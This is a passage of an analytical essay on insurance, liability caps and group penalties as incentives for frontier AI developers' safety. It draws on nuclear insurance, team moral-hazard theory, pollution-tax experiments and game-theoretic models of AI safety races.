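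Trout's 2024 proposal closely follows the nuclear model. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be no-fault and capped. Victims could sue only the AI model's developer, so that insurers could concentrate their money on one company's policy. Developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap, which Trout would set well above what they could pay themselves.

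Compulsory insurance would turn an uncertain future loss into a bill developers must pay now. Trout thinks this matters most for the leading developers, since they may be ahead because they underestimate the danger.

He suggests that raising the cap far above about $200bn would make developers do less rather than take more care, but he gives no data for that figure. In the example, insurance with a $200bn cap and perfectly accurate premiums would make cutting safety cost $2bn a year, but the developer would still gain $1bn. Only a cap of $300bn or more would remove the incentive to cut safety.

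In 2025 Trout asked more generally when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. It can do so only if something, such as a race or an inability to pay damages, already makes companies too careless, and the insurer can correct this. He finds that insurers try harder to prevent losses when they cover a few large customers against catastrophes, because they can't wait to learn about the risk from claims. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry and has no competitors, because a competitor could poach its customers after it had paid to make them safer.

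Under negligence law, however, a monopoly insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping standards low across the industry, because courts often judge whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. This is one reason Trout prefers liability regardless of fault.

He compares two possible laws. The worse one would require many companies to buy about $100m of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would sell it without looking closely at catastrophic risk, and the largest developers would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer with a captive in effect insures itself, so no outsider with money at stake checks its work.

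Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2bn or more of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and pure captives would not qualify. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the limit, about 30 to 50 times the rate for a single-reactor site. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500m.

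The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout expects the mutual to invest more in safety, and its members could vote on the board that oversees them.

The premium would be a weak deterrent. At 10%, a $2bn policy would cost $200m a year, and even doubling the premium would add only another $200m a year, far less than the $3bn that a developer in the example gains by cutting safety. The threat to refuse cover would be much stronger, because a developer without insurance could not lawfully operate. NEIL has similar power over reactor operators. But a board made up of competitors might be reluctant to shut down one of its owners, or too eager to exclude a rival.

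### A tower of coverage

A $2bn policy would cover 0.5% of the losses from a $400bn catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "coverage tower" in which different sources pay for successive parts of a large loss. Private insurers would pay first, and a government backstop would absorb the excess. Catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by frontier developers would supply further money. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if the specified disaster happens.

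A mutual brings in no outside capital, so without the bonds the one in the example could never raise more than its owners' $500bn. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover risks that ordinary insurance cannot and push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Trout and his co-authors expect less of them. Investors must put up the full sum in advance, which makes the bonds expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Someone would also still have to assess the developer's risk before investors could price it.

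The authors think private insurers could cover catastrophic losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They consider losses above about $50bn close to uninsurable without state support. They give no dollar amounts for the layers of the insurance tower, and the proportions in their diagram are illustrative.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. A backstop could weaken the incentives that the lower layers create. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal programme for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy, led to moral hazard. They want the government to demand something in return for a backstop, such as security measures, transparency or a premium.

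Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could benefit. The authors include employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, as well as academics and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a disclaimer, only Trout necessarily endorses the whole paper. Commercial insurers would probably earn less from a mutual owned by developers than from selling policies themselves, so the support for a mutual is not simply self-serving.

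### Where AI differs from nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, but their engineers could inspect a plant and work out how it might fail. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance. He replies that insurers could still base premiums on easily checked facts, such as the scale of a company's operations. That might slow risky development overall, but a developer's premium would stay the same when it skipped a test, so the developer in the example would keep cutting safety. His other answer is more promising. An insurer can require particular safeguards before it sells a policy, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

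An inspection of an AI developer also goes out of date much faster than an inspection of a nuclear plant. Trout and his co-authors write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence an insurer's decisions. They propose frequent technical tests in place of yearly questionnaires. Evaluators with continuing access to a developer could run these tests.

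The nuclear pool spreads its second layer over 95 reactors, while an AI mutual might have only five members, so one catastrophe could wipe out decades of premiums. Developers' losses may also occur at the same time. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single flaw could harm thousands of insured companies at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich, a co-author of the 2026 paper, as telling the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but that he worried about losses that strike everywhere at once. Nuclear accidents can also coincide, as they did at Fukushima in 2011, when three reactors released radiation.

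Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an operator lost little by showing other utilities how it ran its reactor. An AI developer that shared how it works could lose its lead over competitors. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as the nuclear industry has done, but those engineers would be examining their own employer's competitors.

An AI mutual would also cover a different type of loss. NEIL pays when a member's own plant needs repair or cleanup, so members want to prevent the damage itself. An AI mutual would mainly pay for harm to outsiders, and it could save money by defeating their lawsuits as well as by preventing accidents.

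The nuclear liability cap may also be a subsidy. Critics of Price-Anderson argue that it shields operators from the full cost of the worst accidents. Fukushima caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the industry would owe at most $47.8bn. Congress would decide how to handle damage above that limit, and the law specifies no source for the money.

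Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and his co-authors add that the system has earned the government a modest profit. But one would expect a profit before the first very large accident. The subsidy is the risk that victims and taxpayers carry in the meantime, which doesn't appear in the government's accounts. If a law capped AI developers' liability at $16.3bn, the nuclear figure, a developer in the example would expect cutting safety to cost it only $0.16bn a year, down from $1bn with no law.

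No mutual for frontier AI developers is known to exist as of October 2026, and Trout and his co-authors still describe one as a proposal. Trout doubts that developers will form one unless the law pushes them. According to the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI had discussed a different route, setting up a captive, though the company said that it did not have one.

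## Group penalties, individual penalties and free-riding

An insurer can charge a careless developer more only if it can tell which developer is careless. After a catastrophe, a court must likewise identify the careless developer before it can impose an individual penalty. A group penalty doesn't require this, but each developer may then pay only part of the cost of its own carelessness, along with part of the cost of everyone else's. Economists worked out the consequences for workers and farms in the 1980s. Researchers have since tested group penalties on students, coffee-mill managers and borrowers.

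### Why splitting a loss weakens the incentive

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free-riding among people who produce something together. Everyone can see what the team produces, but nobody can see how hard the other members work. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof of the main result.

Each of the *n* members chooses an effort *aᵢ*, which costs that member *vᵢ(aᵢ)*. Together they produce output worth *x*. A sharing rule pays member *i* an amount *sᵢ(x)*, which depends only on total output, and the payments must add up to that output:

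*s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x*

Economists call this condition budget balance. For the team as a whole, each member should add effort until the last unit costs as much as it produces, so that *vᵢ′(aᵢ) = ∂x/∂aᵢ*. A self-interested member instead stops where *vᵢ′(aᵢ) = sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ*, because it counts only its own share of the extra output. The two equations match only if *sᵢ′(x) = 1*, meaning that every member receives the whole of the last dollar produced. A team of two or more can't arrange that, because the members' shares of that dollar must add up to one dollar.

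This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, but a team could also use a rule with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Border shows that such rules fail too. Suppose output falls short by a small amount *ε*. Any member might have caused the shortfall, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level of effort, a member who reduces output by *ε* by slacking saves effort worth about *ε*. Total pay would therefore have to fall by about *nε*, but budget balance allows it to fall by only *ε*, the amount the team lost.

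The same reasoning applies when a group divides a loss. If five developers split the cost of a catastrophe equally, each bears only a fifth of the harm that its own carelessness adds. An unequal split raises one developer's share only by lowering others'. If one developer bears 60% of the loss, the other four share the remaining 40%.

A team can prevent free-riding by giving up budget balance, the requirement that its members divide everything the team produces among themselves. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum, larger than the cost of its effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nobody receives anything if output falls short. A member who slacks while the others work loses the whole payment, so it has a reason to keep working. Someone outside the team has to keep the forfeited money, and Holmstrom argues that this gives a new role to the principal, the party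 the team works for. For AI developers, a government or an independent fund could keep the money, provided that it never returned it to them.

Holmstrom's result has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that when members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can produce efficient effort without breaking the budget. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient, budget-balanced scheme also usually exists when the team's output has more measurable dimensions than the members' total number of choices divided by *n* − 1. With five developers that each choose one level of care, the quotient is 5/4, so two separate measures would be enough. But the measures have to help identify who was careless. If the developers were identical, as in the running example, carelessness by any of them would affect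 the measures in the same way, and the second measure would add nothing.

### Charging every polluter for the whole harm

Water pollution from farms raises the same difficulty. A regulator can measure the fertiliser in a river but can't cheaply trace it to one farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson (1985) proposed charging every suspected polluter based on the total pollution. The idea was published as a journal article in 1988 and became known as the ambient tax.

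Let *x* be the pollution in the river and *x̄* a target. Polluter *i* pays

*Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ* if pollution is above the target, and

*Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ(x − x̄)* if it is not.

The rate *tᵢ* is a charge on each unit of total pollution above the target and a subsidy for each unit below it. The sum *kᵢ* is a fixed penalty for missing the target. A regulator can use either part alone or combine them.

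If one more unit of pollution does $1,000 of harm, the regulator sets the rate, *tᵢ*, at $1,000 for every farm. Under the rate alone, a farm that lets another unit into the river pays $1,000 more, which equals the harm it added, even though the regulator doesn't know which farm released it. The farm has no incentive to free-ride because it doesn't share that cost with its neighbours, who each pay another $1,000 too. With five farms, the regulator collects $5,000 for $1,000 of harm, and this excess breaks the budget in Holmstrom's sense.

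When one farm takes more care, the river is more likely to meet the target and the farm is less likely to pay the fixed penalty, *kᵢ*. The regulator sets *kᵢ* so that the last worthwhile unit of care costs the farm as much as it saves in expected penalties. Bad weather can still push the river over the target, so a careful farm sometimes pays. Because that risk never disappears, more care always lowers a farm's expected penalty, whereas a polluter with its own emission limit has no reason to go below it.

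Segerson notes that the regulator needs to monitor only the river and that farmers can choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution. But the regulator must know what abatement costs, how much harm pollution does and how each farm affects the total. When the river is clean, every farm is paid for the whole improvement, so the subsidies could far exceed the benefit. Using only penalties avoids that expense, but the regulator then can't compensate a farm that does more than its share.

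A government might get results by threatening a tax without collecting it. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied the threat of an ambient tax as a way to encourage voluntary pollution control. They found that the tax's design, including whether it can apply retroactively, determines whether meeting the target at the lowest cost is the only stable outcome.

### When courts identify the culprit 30% of the time

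In the running example so far, courts have always identified the developer responsible. Suppose they can now do so only 30% of the time. As before, cutting safety earns a developer $3bn a year and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $400bn catastrophe. The table compares the possible penalties, counting only the risk added by one developer that cuts safety while the other four stay careful.

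| Penalty after a catastrophe | Expected yearly cost to the developer that cuts | Expected yearly cost to each careful rival | Most it can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, with proof every time | $1bn | Nothing | $100bn |
| Individual, with proof 30% of the time | $0.3bn | Nothing | $100bn |
| Equal split of the harm | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | $400bn |
| All the assets of every developer | $1bn | $1bn | $500bn |
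| Segerson's charge, if developers could pay it | $4bn | $4bn | $2 trillion |

If proof is available only 30% of the time, individual liability costs the developer an expected 1% of 30% of $100bn, or $0.3bn a year. Splitting the harm equally raises that to $0.8bn. Taking everything from all five companies raises it to $1bn, the same as individual liability with perfect proof, but it also bankrupts four careful companies and collects $100bn more than the harm. All three amounts are less than the $3bn the developer gains by cutting its safety work, so it still makes the cuts.

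Only Segerson's charge would stop it. Each developer would owe the full $400bn, so the expected cost of $4bn a year would exceed the gain. But no developer has more than $100bn, so in practice the charge would take all of each developer's assets and deter no more than a penalty of that size.

Group penalties help most when attribution is poor. In the example, an equal split deters more than individual liability whenever courts identify the culprit less than 80% of the time. That threshold is high because the developers are judgment-proof. The responsible developer cannot pay for the whole loss, but an equal split also draws on the other developers' money. If each developer had $400bn to lose, individual liability would cost the careless one $4bn multiplied by the chance of proof, while an equal split would still cost it $0.8bn. The equal split would then deter more only if courts identified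 the culprit less than 20% of the time.

A law could also combine the two penalties, taking $100bn from the culprit when courts can identify it and splitting the harm equally when they can't. Cutting safety would then cost $0.86bn a year, slightly more than under the equal split alone, and each careful rival would expect to pay $0.56bn instead of $0.8bn. But victims would receive more when the culprit was unknown, unless rivals also covered the residual when it was known.

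Random penalties do no better than an equal split if companies care only about expected profit. If a regulator took everything from one developer chosen by lot, the careless developer would expect to lose only $0.2bn a year. A version of Rasmusen's massacre, which would take everything from four of the five developers, raises $400bn and brings the careless developer's expected loss to $0.8bn a year, the same as under an equal split. A company that feared bankruptcy more than its expected cost would find the massacre worse than an equal split.

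Penalties that come only after a catastrophe, whether group or individual, are therefore too small in the example. Segerson designed her charge for something a regulator measures continuously, and an AI version could apply to smaller incidents. If each developer that cuts safety also causes ten serious but survivable incidents a year (another invented figure), a regulator could charge every developer $0.4bn for each incident in the industry above the number that careful developers would cause. Cutting safety would then add $4bn a year to a developer's own charges, which it can afford to pay, so it would have a reason to stop cutting safety regardless of what its rivals do. However, developers would also have a reason to hide incidents, since each hidden incident would save them $2bn in total.

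### Peer policing or joint concealment

Like shared residual liability, an equal split gives rivals a reason to police one another. The four careful developers together expect to lose $3.2bn a year, more than the $2.2bn the careless one gains. They may also know far more about its work than a court does.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn pointed out that members of a group facing collective punishment may press each other to obey, or to resist and keep quiet about violations. Collective punishment works only if obeying is worth more to the members than their best alternative.

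A group penalty could lead developers to conceal evidence instead of improving safety, because somebody must still show that an AI model caused the catastrophe. If the five developers stopped the careless one, they would together avoid $4bn a year in expected penalties and give up its $3bn of extra income, a gain of $1bn. If they instead halved the chance that investigators traced the catastrophe to AI, they would save $2bn a year in expected penalties and keep the extra income. Concealment would therefore be more profitable than safety if hiding the evidence cost less than $1bn a year.

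Policing pays the group better if the careless developer takes the $3bn from its rivals, because stopping the developer then costs the group nothing overall and saves the full $4bn. An individual penalty gives careful rivals no reason to hide anything, and they might win customers by exposing the careless developer.

*Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* found in computer simulations that incentives to work for the common good could lead group members to enforce norms against doing so. The effect of close ties within the group could also reverse, presumably because a close-knit group is better at enforcing whichever norm it adopts.

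Developers also have an incentive to free-ride on each other's policing, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Suppose monitoring costs $0.5bn a year and reliably stops the cutting. Each of the four careful developers would save $0.8bn, so any of them would gain by monitoring alone, but would gain more if another did it.

If the four can't coordinate, each might leave the decision to monitor partly to chance. A developer is indifferent between monitoring and waiting when the chance that none of the other three monitors is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That happens when each developer stays idle about 85% of the time, which leaves a 53% chance that nobody monitors. If monitoring cost $1bn, no developer would do it alone, although the four together would save $3.2bn. Four companies could agree to share the cost more easily than four hundred could, but somebody would have to make sure that each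 one pays.

Second-order free-riding could also undermine concealment. To keep an industry silent, developers must punish those who talk, and each would rather leave that to others. In the simulations, second-order free-riding could therefore benefit the common good, which it usually harms.

### Fines for total pollution in the laboratory

In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) tested group penalties on 16 pairs of coffee-mill managers and 37 pairs of students in Costa Rica. The managers knew this kind of problem from their work, because coffee mills pollute rivers and several mills often share one river basin.

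Each player chose to remove between zero and three units of pollution. The first unit cost 20 points, the second 40 and the third 60, and every unit removed earned a subsidy of 50 points. The best outcome for society was for both players to remove two units. If the pair removed fewer than four in total, it faced a fine of 34 points. In the collective version, the players split the subsidy and the fine equally. In the random version, one player picked by chance paid the whole fine and the other took the whole subsidy. Expected payoffs were the same in both versions. Each pair played at least five rounds of each version without communicating, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random. A manager who reached the best outcome in that round earned about $6.

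In theory, both collective and random fines should have led players to remove two units each. In each group's first game, between 12.5% and 38% of pairs did so in any given round. In the second, the share was usually between 43% and 69%. The managers and the larger group of students started with collective fines, while the other students started with random fines. Both groups of students did better in their second game, so practice seems to have mattered more than the type of fine.

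One of the statistical tests behind this conclusion appears to contain an error, because it uses identical counts for the first games of two student groups that differed in size. The round-by-round results still support the conclusion, because both groups chose the best outcome about 35% of the time in their first game.

The payoffs help explain why players so often missed the target. If both removed two units, each earned 74 points. If one player cheated by removing only one, that player earned 72, just two points less, but the partner's payoff fell to 32. If both removed one unit, each earned 47. Removing two units was therefore better than removing one only for a player at least 88% sure that the partner would also remove two. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a fine of this kind makes cooperation possible but dependent on very high trust.

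The managers were more cautious than the students. With collective fines, the managers met the joint target about two-thirds of the time, while students who played the games in the same order met it half the time. The managers often removed more pollution than they needed to. Every manager who received a random fine removed more pollution for the rest of the game. Only about half of the fined students removed more in the next round, and many of them soon went back to removing less. Alpízar and colleagues suggest that managers may dislike risk more or learn faster from a fine.

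Fines did worse in other experiments. Camacho Cuena and Requate (2004), in *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, found that neither collective nor random fines led players to the efficient outcome, and that experience made them remove even less pollution. A tax and subsidy on total pollution worked better. *Schemes to Regulate Non-Point Water Pollution*, which compares several of these experiments, also reports that both types of fine left players short of the target and became less effective over time. The Costa Rican players, however, improved with experience, so the evidence does not settle whether practice helps.

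The tax's advantage fits the theory. Under a fine for missing a target, a player who expects others to fall short has little reason to make an effort. Under a tax on every unit of pollution, cutting pollution lowers a player's tax bill whatever the others do. The regulator also doesn't need to know the right rate in advance. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) tested taxes whose rates adjusted as the game went on. Once behaviour had settled, players met the pollution standard on average, whether the tax was on total pollution or on each player's own emissions.

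### Collective and individual sanctions compared

Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* compared group and individual penalties more directly, with 108 participants at Columbia University. They played 15 rounds in anonymous groups of three. In each round, every participant received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed returned half a token to every member, so contributing a token increased the group's total but left the contributor with half a token less.

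A computer checked each group with a probability of one third. With individual sanctions, anyone who had contributed fewer than 11 tokens lost 7. With collective sanctions, all three members lost 7 if any of them had contributed fewer than 11. In half of the sessions, members could also punish each other, spending one token for every two they took away.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Individual sanctions | Collective sanctions |
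|---|---|---|
| Members could not punish each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Members could punish each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Collective sanctions seem to have reduced contributions when participants could punish their peers, which is the opposite of what the policing argument predicts, and made no clear difference when they couldn't. Most participants considered collective sanctions unfair, and Chapkovski thinks this explains the result. But this reduction comes from a comparison of only 19 groups, and collective sanctions had no clear effect in the simplest regression that allowed for repeated choices by the same person.

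The design also removed the main advantage of group penalties, which is that they can be applied without knowing who contributed what. The computer knew exactly what each person had contributed, so the collective version punished innocent members needlessly. The fines were also too small to deter a selfish player. Contributing nothing instead of 11 tokens saved 5.5 tokens, while the expected fine under individual sanctions was about 2.3. The developers in the running example similarly stand to gain more from free-riding than they would expect to lose in penalties.

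Peer punishment raised contributions under both kinds of sanction. In theory, purely self-interested players would never pay to punish anyone, because the benefit goes mostly to others. Some players did pay, so second-order free-riding was weaker than the theory predicts.

Group penalties have produced better results when information about individuals is poor. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), players saw the group's total output accurately but received only unreliable signals about what each person had contributed. They could commit in advance to collective punishment if the group missed a target, and they cooperated more under this arrangement than without punishment. Because the commitment was voluntary, they may also have accepted the penalty more readily than one imposed by a computer.

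The interests of whoever controls the penalty also matter. Chapkovski describes an unpublished experiment by Dickson in which one member of a group of five could fine the other four together. Collective fines raised cooperation slightly and briefly when that member earned more from a successful group project, but lowered it when the member's interests conflicted with the group's. Collective fines might also lower cooperation among AI developers if the regulator's budget came from the fines it collected.

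### Removing group liability from Philippine loans

Small lenders have used group liability for decades. Borrowers join a group and must cover the debts of any member who fails to repay, which should encourage them to choose reliable partners and watch them. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials of this at a bank in the Philippines. In one trial, the bank removed group liability from existing groups. In the other, it randomly assigned villages to group or individual loans. All the groups continued to meet every week.

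Default did not rise in the short or long run after existing groups switched to individual liability. Three years later, the groups that had switched were larger. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, the switch also reduced the chance that a lending centre would dissolve by 13.7 percentage points, or 37%. That implies a fall from roughly 37% to 23%. But bank officers were less willing to open individual-liability groups in new areas, which slowed the programme's growth.

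This is strong evidence that group liability can add little, because the trials involved real debts and lasted for years. But a bank always knows which borrower has missed a payment. Weekly meetings may also have preserved some of the social pressure that group liability was meant to create. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether group penalties would help when nobody can identify the culprit, which is the situation where group penalties have an advantage in the running example.

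### From students and borrowers to frontier developers

The Costa Rican managers resemble the people who run AI companies more closely than the students do, and their caution suggests that student experiments may underestimate how well companies would respond to fines. But the managers each stood to earn about $6, with no company at risk and no shareholders to answer to. The findings on peer punishment may also apply poorly to companies, because people in experiments pay to punish those who let them down, perhaps out of anger, while a board would have to justify the expense.

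Players in the pollution games saw the results of their choices after every round and had at least five rounds to learn from them. Developers may get no such practice with a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe. Charges for smaller incidents would be closer to the laboratory conditions, if developers reported the incidents.

The laboratory groups were also anonymous and, in Costa Rica, could not communicate. The few frontier AI developers know each other, hire each other's staff and can negotiate in detail. They could use those contacts to share the cost of monitoring, or to coordinate what they let investigators find.

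## Safety commitments that bind only those who sign

Courts and regulators impose most of the penalties described so far. Under a shared commitment, penalties could instead apply only to developers that signed it. Mathematical models by The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors suggest that such a commitment could work even though a developer that wants to cut safety can refuse to sign. In these models, signatories take safety precautions only when competing with each other, so a developer that stays out gains no head start over them.

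### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers that takes *W* rounds of safe work to finish. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1.

In every round, the developers share a market income of *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*, and two that finish together split it. Unsafe work can cause a disaster, in which the developer loses everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is *pᵣ* for a developer that always works unsafely, and half that for one that works unsafely half the time.

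Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, later added penalties and agreements to the race. They set *s* at 1.5, *W* at 100, *B* at 10,000, *b* at 4 and *c* at 1. With these values and a 60% risk of disaster, a developer can expect these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
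| This developer always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| This developer always unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

Each developer would earn 51 if both worked safely and 30.8 if both worked unsafely. But each would earn more by working unsafely, whatever its rival did.

### Three zones of risk

With a prize this large, market income and safety costs hardly affect the result. Ignoring them leaves simpler payoffs, measured here in units of *B*/2*W*, the prize money that each of two safe developers earns per round:

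| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| This developer always safe | 1 | 0 |
| This developer always unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *pᵣ*) | *s*(1 − *pᵣ*) |

The speed *s* multiplies the unsafe payoffs because an unsafe developer finishes sooner and so earns the prize over fewer rounds. Two developers are better off both working safely if 1 > *s*(1 − *pᵣ*), which means

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/*s*.

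Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to find out which behaviour would spread. They imagined a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. A player who earns *f_A* copies one who earns *f_B* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*f_B* − *f_A*))), where a higher *β* makes players more sensitive to differences in earnings. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

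In a large population, this kind of learning favours whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row of the table gives 1 for safe work and 3*s*(1 − *pᵣ*) for unsafe work. Safe work therefore spreads only if

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The two boundaries create three zones. With *s* at 1.5, they are:

| Zone | Risk of disaster | Better for the two developers | What learning favours |
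|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Trust can solve the problem only in the part of the dilemma zone where the risk is above about 67%, or 1 − 1/(2*s*). Below that level, a developer does better by working unsafely even if its rival works safely. Above it, a developer does best by matching its rival, so it will work safely if it is confident enough that the rival will too. At a 70% risk, it would have to be about 80% sure that the rival will work safely.

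Retaliation does not help here, although Askell and colleagues hoped that developers that meet repeatedly could use it to deter each other from unsafe conduct. When Han and colleagues included a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, the boundaries stayed the same. By the time the careful developer retaliates, its rival is half a step ahead and keeps that lead until it wins the prize. Taking away an unsafe developer's market income when someone discovers its conduct makes no difference either, because that income is so small compared with the prize.

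If the race is very long, market income matters more than the prize. The conflict can then reverse, with developers learning to work safely even where both would earn more by taking risks.

### Punishing all unsafe work

In the 2021 version, penalties slow a developer down. Under peer punishment, a developer can reduce an unsafe rival's speed by *s_β* but loses *s_α* of its own speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes the penalty, and the safe developer loses no speed. If *s_β* is 1, an unsafe developer's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe one.

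A penalty this strong can stop unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but it also stops unsafe work in the innovation zone, where such work is beneficial in the model. At a 10% risk, two unsafe developers can each expect to earn 69.3 per round, while two safe ones earn 51. A penalty that made both work safely would reduce each one's earnings by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their results, it affected a large part of the innovation zone when peer punishment hurt the punisher a little and the punished much more (*s_α* = 0.3 and *s_β* = 1).

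Institutional punishment had the same drawback. Halving the penalty reduced over-regulation but also made the penalty less effective in the dilemma zone.

A regulator that knew the risk and speed advantage of unsafe work could limit punishment to the dilemma zone. But early in a technology's development, nobody has the data to estimate them. By the time the risk becomes clear, the technology may be in wide use and hard to control.

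### Penalties for signatories only

The 2021 paper's solution is to let developers choose whether the penalties apply to them. Before the race, each decides whether to promise safe work, at some cost to itself. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. The penalty for unsafe work then applies only to developers that signed.

Han and colleagues compare five strategies, which have plainer names here than in the paper:

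| Strategy | Signs? | Under an agreement | Without an agreement | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Passive signatory | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Careful non-signatory | No | – | Safe | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe | No |

With peer punishment, open risk-takers dominate in the innovation zone and enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. Careful non-signatories dominate in the upper part of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone, where the danger is enough to make developers act safely without an agreement. In all three zones, the most common behaviour is therefore the one that is best for the two developers in the model. These results held when learning was ten times more or less sensitive to earnings.

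The agreement works mainly because enforcers and passive signatories work unsafely against anyone who has not signed. At a 60% risk, two enforcers earn 51 each. If an open risk-taker replaces either one, both developers work unsafely and earn 30.8 each, so enforcers do better on average. At a 10% risk, two enforcers still earn 51 each, but an open risk-taker earns 69.3 against anyone who works unsafely in return, so not signing is more profitable.

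If we ignore the cost of signing, enforcers beat open risk-takers whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which happens when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. The option of signing therefore lowers the risk above which learning favours safety from 78% to 33%, provided that nobody cheats.

Penalties are needed to deter cheating. At a 60% risk, an unpunished cheat would earn 61 against a signatory that kept its promise. If punishment reduces the enforcer's speed by 0.3 (*s_α*) and the cheat's by 1 (*s_β*), the enforcer moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the enforcer can win the race. If the enforcer instead loses a full unit of speed, it stops moving while the cheat continues at 0.5.

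With such inefficient punishment, some cheats survived and unsafe work became more common in the dilemma zone. Still, at a 60% risk, agreements led to less unsafe work than punishing everyone did, for most strengths of punishment. At 75% and 90%, safe work dominated with or without agreements. The paper concludes that developers need an effective way to punish violations, and suggests damaging a violator's public reputation.

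Peer punishment also allows second-order free-riding. If nobody cheats, signatories who comply but don't punish do as well as enforcers, so nothing prevents them from becoming more common. Once few signatories punish, others can gain by cheating. An institution avoids this problem by punishing cheats itself. The paper reports similar results for a version of the model with an institution instead of enforcers, but it leaves out what the institution would have to spend.

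### More than two developers

Adding developers makes the dilemma worse. For *N* developers, learning favours safe work only if

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/(*N* *H_N* *s*),

where *H_N* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five developers and *s* at 1.5, the risk must exceed 94%, although safe work is better for the group as a whole above 33%. In a larger field, it is more likely that at least one developer works unsafely, and that developer beats all the safe ones to the prize.

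The 2021 paper doesn't model agreements among more than two developers, although it says larger groups would probably lead to broadly the same conclusions. Two developers have an agreement only if both sign. If four out of five sign, the agreement needs a participation threshold to determine whether those four are bound.

In the version of the running example where speed only takes business from rivals, four signatories could press the fifth developer to sign by threatening to cut safety too if it stays out. Staying out would then lose the fifth developer $1bn a year instead of gaining it $2bn, so it would do better to sign. But carrying out the threat would raise each signatory's yearly loss from $0.75bn to $1bn. It would also raise the public's expected harm, which the model leaves out, from $4bn to $20bn.

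### Breaches that everyone can see

In the model, each developer knows after every round whether its rival worked safely, and an enforcer never punishes the wrong one. Real inspections are slower and less certain. Suppose an inspector had a 5% chance of noticing unsafe work in each round. A developer that kept cheating would almost certainly be caught during a 100-round race. But on average this would take 20 rounds, and by then it would be 10 steps ahead. Punishment would have to slow it enough to cancel that lead.

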